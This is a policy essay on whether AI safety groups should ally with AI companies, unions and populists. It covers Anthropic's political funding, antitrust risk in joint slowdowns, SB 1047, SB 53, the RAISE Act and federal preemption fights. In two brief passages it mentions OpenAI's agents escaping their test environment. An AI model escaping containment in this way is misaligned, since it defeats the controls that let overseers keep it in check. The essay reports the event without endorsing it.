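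It is hard to tell how much the group depends on Anthropic. All the disclosed money that Gage found came from the company, and Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a political spending tracker, calls the network "funded chiefly" by it. But Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million. If the figure is right, Anthropic's share was at most 25% then and at most 40% after the July gift. Outsiders can't tell how many of the group's undisclosed donors own shares in Anthropic or work there.

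According to the February announcement, Public First Action has four priorities:

- more public information about how the leading developers manage risks
- a federal framework for AI, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips
- rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic says these policies aren't for its own benefit, because they would bring companies like itself more scrutiny. It also wants transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would exempt the small rival in the example above. But Anthropic competes mainly with other large developers, and some of its requests would help it against them. In July it asked for measures against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of another company's model. Export controls would also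 hold back its Chinese rivals. There are decent security arguments for both, but an AI safety group should want to hear them from someone who doesn't sell AI.

Critics on the left object mainly to AI companies' political spending. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic as part of "Big AI", with OpenAI and the investors behind Leading the Future. It calculates that they gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. This objection applies even if Anthropic's policies are good.

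Critics on the right usually accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or officials that should restrain it. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Trump has made nearly the opposite complaint, asking why AI companies want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Anthropic is unlikely to seek a law that would bankrupt it, but it might benefit from a milder one.

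### The case for accepting a company

The argument for taking a company into a coalition has four premises:

1. Campaigns for AI rules need money, and AI companies have more of it than most other possible allies.
2. Companies know things about their systems that outsiders can't easily find out.
3. If a company that would have to obey a rule supports it, opponents will struggle to call the rule unworkable.
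4. When one company breaks ranks, legislators can vote for a rule without going against the whole industry.

AI companies' money is useful, since Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). But Public First Action says it raised at least $60 million without Anthropic, so company money may be easier to replace than it looks. It also doesn't guarantee results. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost.

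AI companies have technical knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Legislators could hardly have learned this so soon from anyone else. But a company chooses what to tell them. It has the same reason to hide an awkward finding as the lobbyists in Dodyk's model, and other researchers can't repeat its tests without access to the model. A law that requires disclosure or protects whistleblowers would give legislators some of the same information without an alliance.

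The third premise seems the best of the four. A legislator who has heard that safety tests will destroy the industry can point to a company that is willing to run them. But the company may be willing because it already runs them, in which case its support is weak evidence that competitors could cope or that a stricter rule would work. Support is stronger evidence when the rule would burden the company. In its July announcement, Anthropic says governments should be able to block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, which could include its own. But a company risks little by supporting a power that Congress may never grant. Its support would be better evidence if it continued when a bill with such a clause was about to pass.

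The industry is clearly split. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, connect the heavy midterm spending to this split. A split helps if undecided legislators trust the company that broke ranks, but Anthropic won't have the trust of a Republican who believes Sacks. Each camp's spending may also help the other raise money. Public First Action's organisers attributed their June surge in donations to a backlash against spending by Leading the Future's side.

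### The case for keeping companies out

The main worry is that a company inside the coalition will shape the rule to suit itself. Defenders of such alliances reply that the company will lobby on the bill anyway and can't dictate the result. Yandle credits the economist Sam Peltzman with showing that no interest group gets everything it wants, because politicians have to satisfy several at once. That is true, but membership gives a company an early look at the draft and the other members' endorsement of any changes it wins, which ordinary lobbying doesn't. A coalition can avoid most of this problem by finishing the text before asking any company for support.

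Dependence is harder to prevent. Anthropic doesn't need to give Public First Action orders to influence it, because a group that gets perhaps a third of its income from one company will hesitate to attack that company. The usual reply is that money a group has already received gives the donor less influence than money it hopes to get next year, and that a group with several donors can afford to lose one.

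There is a little evidence both for and against Public First Action's independence from Anthropic. In July, the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* listed Josh Hawley among the politicians the group was supporting. Two months later, Hawley refused to consider an antitrust exemption that Amodei wanted. This shows that Hawley is independent of Anthropic, but not necessarily that the group is.

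The hope of future money could affect many more groups. In October, Anthropic announced a fund that could make large donations to nonprofits (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). If shareholders approve, the fund will start with 5% of the company's shares, worth almost $50 billion if the company is worth close to $1 trillion, the figure the Campaign Legal Center gives. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, but a nonprofit hoping for a grant may still be careful about what it says about the company.

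Finally, recruiting an AI company may drive away better allies. Unions represent people whose jobs AI companies hope to automate, and the Trump allies who asked for compulsory testing in May are openly hostile to AI executives. The Future of Life Institute planned its January meeting in New Orleans with this problem in mind, deliberately leaving out leading industry figures such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk and inviting unions, religious groups and other civil-society organisations. Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration* attributes this account to Emilia Javorsky of the institute and links the decision to worries about corporate power.

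People from AI companies could still sign afterwards. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft did, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* now lists his name beside Steve Bannon's. Populists seem willing to accept an executive who endorses a text that others wrote, though they might have felt differently if he had helped draft it. With this approach, the institute did without the companies' technical advice, which matters less for a list of principles than for a bill with testing requirements.

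### When competitors agree to slow down

A coalition faces an added legal problem if it includes more than one AI company. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together so that it could improve safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California.

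In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so subscribers will get less for their money. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Their lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety.

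A safety motive may not be much of a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The plaintiffs' bigger difficulty is proving an agreement. Four executives can praise the same idea in public without having promised each other anything, and Altman's response also welcomed federal safety requirements. It would also be hard to calculate what a subscriber lost because a better model arrived late.

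The suit leaves room for policy coalitions. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. Anthropic and Google could therefore join an AI safety group in asking Congress to require a slowdown, but they would take a risk if they agreed to slow down before Congress acted.

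Writing a private standard carries more antitrust risk than lobbying. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused lobbying's antitrust immunity to makers of steel electrical conduit, who had packed a standards association's meeting with their own voters to keep out plastic conduit. An AI safety group could also get into trouble by acting as a go-between. If it told Google that Anthropic would delay a model provided that Google did the same, a court might treat the group as part of the deal. Coalitions would be wise to keep release dates out of their meetings.

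Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. According to Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), some senators tried to put an antitrust exemption for AI into the annual defence bill. People who agree on little else oppose the exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and the Trump administration later called their request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics of monopoly outside the government also distrust the request, which Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call a ruse.

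The companies may not need an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives them more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the contributing experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An AI safety group that campaigned for an exemption would annoy Hawley and the opponents of monopoly to get something that official guidance might provide. A law or court order that slowed every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies could obey it without agreeing with each other.

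### The climate alliance of 2007 to 2010

Environmental groups have already tried a close alliance with companies they wanted to regulate. The US Climate Action Partnership, one of Dodyk's examples, began in January 2007, when ten companies, including General Electric and the coal-burning utility Duke Energy, joined four environmental organisations in asking Congress for a cap-and-trade law. Under such a law, the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Jim Rogers, who ran Duke, often said that companies that took no part in negotiating the rules would be harmed by them.

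The partnership's detailed plan of January 2009 called for cutting emissions to between 14% and 20% below their 2005 level by 2020, and by 80% by 2050. Besides free permits, it offered companies generous "offsets", which would let them pay for cuts elsewhere instead of making their own. The National Wildlife Federation, which had joined after the launch, left because it thought the plan too weak.

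In June 2009 the House passed a bill along these lines by 219 votes to 212, with only eight Republicans in favour. The bill would have given away about 85% of the permits at first, although Barack Obama had wanted to auction all of them. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010, before the Senate had settled on a bill. Lindsey Graham, the one Republican senator helping to write it, withdrew in April. In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, abandoned the effort without holding a vote.

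The alliance had all four advantages that a company is supposed to bring. It had money and expertise, it had split the industry, and Duke's support made it harder to argue that a cap would ruin electricity companies. These advantages did not win the Republican votes that the bill needed in the Senate, so the companies were useful but not pivotal. The departures in February suggest that some of them cared more about particular clauses than about having a law.

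Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, blamed the environmental groups' strategy in a 2013 report, *Naming the Problem*. She argued that they had expected business partners to deliver moderate Republicans, who were already more afraid of their own conservative voters. The groups had bargained in Washington and bought advertising, but they hadn't organised people across the states to push Congress. Supporters of Obama's health care law had built such a network from unions and community groups, and their bill passed. Skocpol also thought cap-and-trade was too complicated to inspire anyone. She preferred to charge for emissions and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend, which would give them a reason to defend the law.

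There are good objections to this. The climate writer Joe Romm thought she blamed Obama too little, since he had put health care first and did little to push the climate bill. The comparison with health care is also weaker than it looks, because the White House made a private deal with drug companies to pass that law. Several Democratic senators from coal and manufacturing states disliked the climate bill, and unemployment was close to 10%, so it isn't obvious that local organisers could have changed those senators' minds. Congress also had a chance to consider the dividend. In December 2009, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, introduced a bill that would have returned most of the money to the public, but it never reached a vote.

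Skocpol's point about Republicans is more convincing than her remedy, and it applies fairly directly to AI. Anthropic can offer a coalition money and expertise, but Republican senators show little sign of taking its advice. They are more likely to listen to populist conservatives and churches. Republican voters already distrust AI companies, so AI safety groups have a better chance of winning over these voters than environmentalists had in 2009, provided the groups don't look like the companies' agents.

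## Policy concessions and commitments to allies

AI safety groups face the same kind of bargaining as the climate alliance did, and they can pay for an ally in three ways:

- They can water down the text, accepting a weaker clause so that another organisation will sign.
- They can support an ally's demand in return, such as a union's bill on workplace surveillance. This takes staff time and may make enemies of people who had no quarrel with them.
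- They can lose the freedom to accept a later deal. A group that has promised to stand with parents' organisations can't easily take an offer that includes safety tests but nothing for children.

The freedom a group gives up by joining a coalition is easy to overlook because the loss has no effect on the day it joins and is rarely written into a contract. A member can usually leave whenever it likes, but the allies it abandons will remember, and other organisations will hear about it.

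### A test for joining

A group should join a coalition if

p × V − D > a × U

Here p is the chance that the joint policy passes, V is what that policy is worth to the group, and D is the expected value of the deals the group gives up by joining. The variable a is the chance that the group could pass its preferred policy alone, and U is what that policy would be worth to it.

In a hypothetical example, a group values its ideal law at 100 points and has a 5% chance of passing it alone, so working alone has an expected value of 5 points. With allies, it would have a 30% chance of passing a weaker law worth 40 points, for an expected value of 12. If these were the only considerations, the group should join.

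Now suppose that joining also rules out a deal with the AI industry. The deal had a 20% chance of happening and would have been worth 60, so D is 12:

(0.30 × 40) − (0.20 × 60) = 12 − 12 = 0

Zero is less than 5, so the group should stay out. The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of the deal is below about 12%, joining is better again. Two advocates can therefore disagree about joining just because one puts the chance at 10% and the other at 15%.

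V already counts weakened text and favours to allies, which is why the joint law is worth only 40. D should include only deals that the group could have had outside the coalition and can't have inside it. This is hard to judge because an industry may make a good offer only after a coalition has blocked everything else it tried. If the other members would have blocked those attempts without the group, it could have stayed out and taken the deal. Otherwise, there would have been no offer, and the group gave up nothing by joining.

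The test also works for an alliance that wants to stop a law. In that case V is the value of keeping things as they are.

### What sponsors conceded in California and New York

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. It had three official sponsors, the organisations that help write and promote a Californian bill. Two were Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns mainly on economic inequality and championed the bill's provision for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. CalCompute would do little to prevent a catastrophe, but it gave people who weren't worried about one a reason to support the bill.

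The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported SB 1047. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Wiener made concessions throughout. To reassure start-ups, he limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In August, at Anthropic's request, he dropped a proposed state agency, removed criminal penalties for false statements, and largely stopped the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before they had caused harm. Anthropic then said, without endorsing the bill, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

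The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The bill's focus on expensive models, a concession to small companies, thus became part of his stated reason for the veto. It may not have been his real reason, since a year later he signed a law that also concentrates on the largest developers. Wiener had bargained mostly with companies, although the bill's fate depended on Newsom.

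Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored the earlier bill, sponsored this one with the Secure AI Project. It required companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. It didn't require companies to be able to shut a model down, and Wiener dropped the requirement for outside audits before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill in early September 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The bill kept CalCompute, though the state still had to find money for it.

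New York's RAISE Act lost more after it passed. Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. The version the legislature approved in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December, more than 150 parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it without changes. She signed it that month, but only after the sponsors agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's. The agreement removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

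| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act (law, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $1 million |

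The sponsors accepted a much smaller V for a higher p, though how much smaller is debatable. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a short and very general safety plan, and that the state can't realistically demand a better one. But Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the weak requirements were sensible because legislators meant these laws as a foundation for later ones. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which requires the outside audits that California dropped. Concessions do less harm when another legislature can reverse them the next year, and federal preemption would prevent that.

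### The alliance against the moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still pending in their state legislatures. Senate Republicans, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, rewrote the moratorium as a condition of receiving federal broadband money.

The moratorium's opponents ranged from AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) to the children's group Common Sense Media, the Teamsters, musicians' organisations and Steve Bannon. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote against it, as did 17 Republican governors and about 260 state legislators. They didn't all coordinate, and some probably never spoke to each other, but organisations in Washington shared information and pressed the same undecided senators.

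Two days before the vote, Cruz tried to split the opposition by agreeing to a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee who wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on copying a performer's voice or likeness. It offered AI safety groups nothing. Child-safety advocates and populist conservatives attacked it anyway, arguing that another clause made the exemptions almost worthless, and Blackburn withdrew her support the next day.

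On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it. Senators felt less strongly than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he knew he would lose. If every Democrat opposed the moratorium, the alliance needed only four Republicans. AI safety groups would have struggled to find those four on their own, so joining the alliance greatly raised their chance of success in this case. California and New York then passed the laws that the moratorium would have frozen.

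No document committed the groups to anything after the vote. But the alliance had stayed together when Cruz offered some of its members a separate deal, and unions and child-safety groups could reasonably expect AI safety groups to be as loyal if an offer ever suited only them. The allies opposed preemption together again in late 2025, when Congress considered adding it to the annual defence bill and then left it out.

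By May 2026, ARI and Encode had also committed themselves publicly by joining Public Citizen, Demand Progress, the youth group Design It For Us and a local chapter of the progressive network Indivisible in a petition to Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts. It urged her not to cosponsor a still-unpublished bill that would ban state AI laws. The petition already had over 3,800 signatures when it launched, according to MacKenzie's *Voters Warn Trahan*.

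### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to join him in a new attempt. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. On 4 June 2026 they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that two more Democrats and two more Republicans joined them.

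Bullock considered the proposal the best federal framework for frontier AI safety introduced so far. The leading developers would have to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as they do in California. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would get $100 million a year and license independent auditors to check the developers' work. In Illinois, companies will hire and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. To prevent this, the federal centre could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licence of an auditor who approved everything. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for safety plans, which might address vague plans like xAI's.

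In exchange, for three years states could not have any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft's defenders pointed out that states could still regulate how people used AI. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), well over 100 organisations replied that this distinction fails in practice. They argued that if a state forbids a chatbot to explain how to make a bioweapon, the company has to train the model differently, which counts as development. They also worried that an attorney general with a small budget might not risk years in court against the richest companies in the world, even if the companies would eventually lose.

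Bullock also thought courts would probably read the clause broadly. He cited a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could no longer walk. California had written the ban as a rule for sellers, but the court treated it as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law didn't allow states to give. By the same reasoning, the draft would almost certainly have cancelled a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps several states' rules on children's chatbots. Bullock was even more concerned about the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when AI will be more dangerous. He concluded that the draft would do more harm than good unless its preemption clause was narrowed.

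### Why the groups said no

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gave a similar reason. In ARI's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, he objected that the draft turns the states' minimum standards into a national maximum. State legislators had acted for two decades while Congress stalled, and he didn't want to stop them when the technology was changing so fast. He also thought Congress could pass the safety provisions without preempting state laws.

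The signatories of the Demand Progress letter acknowledged that the draft contained "worthwhile provisions" but saw no reason to accept a ban on state laws in exchange. They included large unions, Common Sense Media, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, songwriters, environmental groups and one prominent AI safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI. Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 53, also signed. ARI and Encode did not, though they had worked with Demand Progress on the petition.

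The letter's signatories wanted Congress to leave state laws alone until it offered "far stronger protections" in "each area it would erase". An AI safety group that accepts this condition can't trade a state's child-safety laws for federal audits, however good the audits are. It can still accept a federal law that replaces only state laws on catastrophic risk, if the replacement is much stronger.

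The draft's preemption threatened state officials' own authority. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* reports that legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, led by a Democrat from Massachusetts and a Republican from Ohio. House Democrats' own House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy also declined to support the draft. Its *STATEMENT* (2026) said that the proposal fell short of "the enormity of the moment", and that many civil-society and labour organisations thought it couldn't even serve as a basis for discussion.

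ARI's advertisements against Trahan were much cruder than Carson's arguments. *Keller on states' rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes one that accused her of siding with "AI oligarchs" who wanted to roll back civil rights. Another played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about a chatbot and a boy's suicide, and a gunman who may have got advice from a chatbot before a school shooting. It ended by asking viewers to phone Trahan.

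### Leicht's argument that alliances lock advocates in

Leicht already wanted AI safety groups to make this kind of bargain in 2025, when he backed a proposal by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, to give the Tech Right federal preemption in return for rules on frontier safety. He argued that the Tech Right had money and experts but few voters, so a truce would help it too. He also argued that if populists replaced it in the White House, AI safety groups would have to deal with people who understood the technology less.

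After the groups rejected the Great American AI Act, Leicht, in *The Flood*, blamed two earlier decisions. They had bet that time was on their side and that a better offer would come. They had also committed themselves to the alliance against the moratorium. His argument about that commitment runs roughly as follows:

1. The alliance is so broad that its members agree on little except their opposition to preemption.
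2. Most of them, including unions, child-safety groups and populists, would never give up state laws for a narrow package on AI safety.
3. An AI safety group that wants to keep these allies must therefore refuse such a package, even if it would reduce catastrophic risk.
4. The industry has long wanted preemption, so this is one of the few things AI safety groups could trade for a federal law.
5. A loud refusal also warns other politicians not to propose a compromise of their own.

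Leicht calls each of the groups' decisions reasonable in itself and says the draft would probably have failed anyway. He fears that a legislator who cares about AI safety but disagrees with unions about the economy will now keep quiet. He would like several organisations with different allies, so that one of them is always free to negotiate. He also gives the main counterargument, that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and can't build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion.

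The petition is the best evidence that the groups were locked in, because in it they opposed a bill they couldn't yet read. They knew that Obernolte wanted preemption, but not how much he would offer for it. The advertisements also support Leicht because, as he points out, they left out the draft's safety provisions and focused on preemption and the harms the allies cared about.

But an AI safety group with no allies could also have rejected the draft on its merits. Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy" and liked the federal framework more than almost anyone, still thought the draft would make things worse as written. He also disputes Leicht's second premise. He thought that most of the AI safety community, and other opponents such as child-safety advocates, would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the state laws on frontier safety. Trahan and Obernolte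 soon gave these groups a chance to show whether he was right.

### A narrower bill

On 23 July 2026, seven weeks after publishing the draft, the same six members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act. They had separated the rules on frontier models from the rest of the draft and narrowed the preemption to state laws on catastrophic risk. The largest developers would have to retain independent auditors. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, an auditor that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could consider an emergency order. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, notes that developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, which is New York's deadline, instead of 15 days, which is California's.

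Several critics changed their position. Lori Trahan's office's *What They're Saying* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had joined the May petition, calling the new bill "meaningfully better" and promising to keep working with its authors. Bullock called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, and Leicht thought it was worth supporting. The Alliance for a Better Future, which includes conservatives and child-safety advocates, also praised it. The quotations include none from a union, and because Trahan's office chose them, they can't show how the whole coalition felt.

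ARI moved less. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed some of the revisions but had four main complaints:

- The bill would cancel state laws at once, although the federal auditing system would take years to set up.
- The preemption had no end date, whereas the June draft's would have lasted three years.
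- Courts might apply it to laws protecting patients and consumers.
- Developers would still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model, unless the government stepped in.

He could have made all these points with no allies to protect. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute that supported the bill, also wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI added that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

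So the commitment was less binding than Leicht feared. It made the groups refuse a trade that would have hurt their allies, but it didn't stop Encode from welcoming a bill that mostly spared those allies. Bullock's prediction was fairly accurate, at least for the groups that spoke publicly.

The refusal may also have got the groups a better offer. In 2025 the industry's allies wanted to preempt state laws and, in Bullock's words, replace them with "essentially nothing". A year later they were offering federal audits, and by July they were asking to preempt fewer state laws in return. Scott Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, credits researchers, experts and civil-society advocates with improving the bill (quoted in Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But the offer might have improved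 without any petition or advertisements, because Mythos had frightened many people in Washington that spring and OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment the month the Act appeared.

It also got worse in some respects. The sponsors made the preemption permanent and left out the money for a strong regulator. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office" if Congress passes the bill in close to its current form.

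Waiting for legislation has also caused problems. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used its powers over exports to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock thinks hurried decisions like this, made without clear legal authority, will continue until Congress passes a law.

By the joining test, AI safety groups appear to have been right to join the alliance of 2025. They helped save the states' power to pass frontier laws, which three states have used. In return they may have given up the June 2026 draft, but it had little chance of passing and Bullock judged it a bad deal. This assessment leaves out any deals that legislators never proposed because they had seen what happened to Trahan, since nobody can count them.

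### Where preemption stands

In September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported the same month that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it.

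At the end of November, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, was still arguing for a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress was considering federal minimum standards that states could exceed. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the Democrats' victory in the midterms could lead to a federal standard, but that laws will still vary from state to state.

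With Democrats in charge of the committees, it will be even harder to pass a deal that gives up state laws that unions and child-safety groups support in exchange for frontier safety measures alone. AI safety groups therefore lose less by promising to refuse such a deal. But the bill will still need Trump's signature, and he may well ask for preemption in return.

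## When a coalition's aims move away from catastrophic risk

A coalition's effort can shift from its original aim to something else without anyone deciding that it should. Sociologists call this goal displacement. Robert Merton used the phrase in 1940 to describe officials who come to care more about following a procedure than about its purpose. Goal displacement differs from a bargain such as Scott Wiener's decision to drop outside audits from SB 53, where everyone involved could see what the bill had lost.

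Goal displacement in a coalition often results from turnout. Suppose an AI safety group and its allies hold two public meetings. Two hundred people come to hear about a planned data centre, and 15 come to hear about tests for dangerous models. The organisers book a bigger hall for the next data-centre meeting, hire someone good at running such events, and tell donors how many people came. A year later, the coalition's website may still list safety tests as its main demand, although no staff have worked on them for months. Unlike a concession, which shows up in the text of a bill, goal displacement may not show up in any document, so members would have to look at how the staff spend their time.

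### Leicht's case against a popular movement

Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, predicted something like this in September 2025. Some people in AI safety had decided that quiet expert advice was failing and that they needed a mass movement to put pressure on politicians. Leicht thought it would probably do more harm than good. Part of his worry was about reputation, since opponents could dismiss real public concern as astroturfing and blame experts for what protesters did. The rest was about where the movement would end up:

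1. People want AI regulation for mixed reasons, and few of them got there through arguments about misuse or loss of control. A large movement therefore has to draw on worries about jobs, the environment, inequality and big technology companies.
2. Movements hold together around specific demands, and changing a demand can feel like betrayal. But useful safety policy keeps changing with the technology.
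3. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so leaders can't show their members that an unfamiliar new demand is working.
4. Several causes close to AI safety are easier to explain and more attractive politically.
5. Those causes will gradually take over the movement.

Leicht's example of a movement that couldn't change its demand is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people with very different motives behind one policy, and after the referendum the UK Independence Party did badly. But in 2024 its former leader, Nigel Farage, won 14% of the national vote with a new party that campaigned mainly on immigration. Many of his voters had cared about immigration all along, which fits Leicht's conclusion.

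### How well the premises hold up

The claim about mixed motives has the most evidence. Much of it comes from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI below unemployment, mental health, war and climate change as a problem facing society. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also reports a separate test of messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk was "the lowest-performing theme across all demographics".

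A message can fail even with people who are already worried. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% say they are concerned about losing control of AI. They think such concern rarely leads to action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers that resemble something in their own lives. News reports tend instead to present Seismic's research as a ranking of worries. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, for instance, ranks existential risk below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

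Both sides can use these results. Leicht can say that people who join over jobs and children will want to work on jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms anyway, because this will make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for regulation. They cite Google-style search data showing almost no interest in "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots. That is decent evidence that a present harm can interest people in regulation, but not that they wanted regulation of catastrophic risk. Seismic measured what attracts people, not what they do once they have joined, which is Leicht's worry. The fieldwork also predates Anthropic's Mythos and the escape of OpenAI's agents, which may have changed how people respond to warnings about catastrophe.

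Safety policy has changed less than Leicht expected. From SB 1047 in 2024 to the FRONTIER Act in 2026, the main American bills have included written safety plans and incident reports, and most have also included outside audits at some stage. But the thresholds go out of date. Leicht gives two examples, a pause at the level of GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model in 2023) and rules for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and says a movement built on either would be stuck with an unworkable demand. A movement could avoid this by asking for independent tests and leaving the threshold to an agency. Leicht answers that modest demands such as transparency don't excite anyone. But a ban on superintelligence does, and that demand has stayed the same since 2025.

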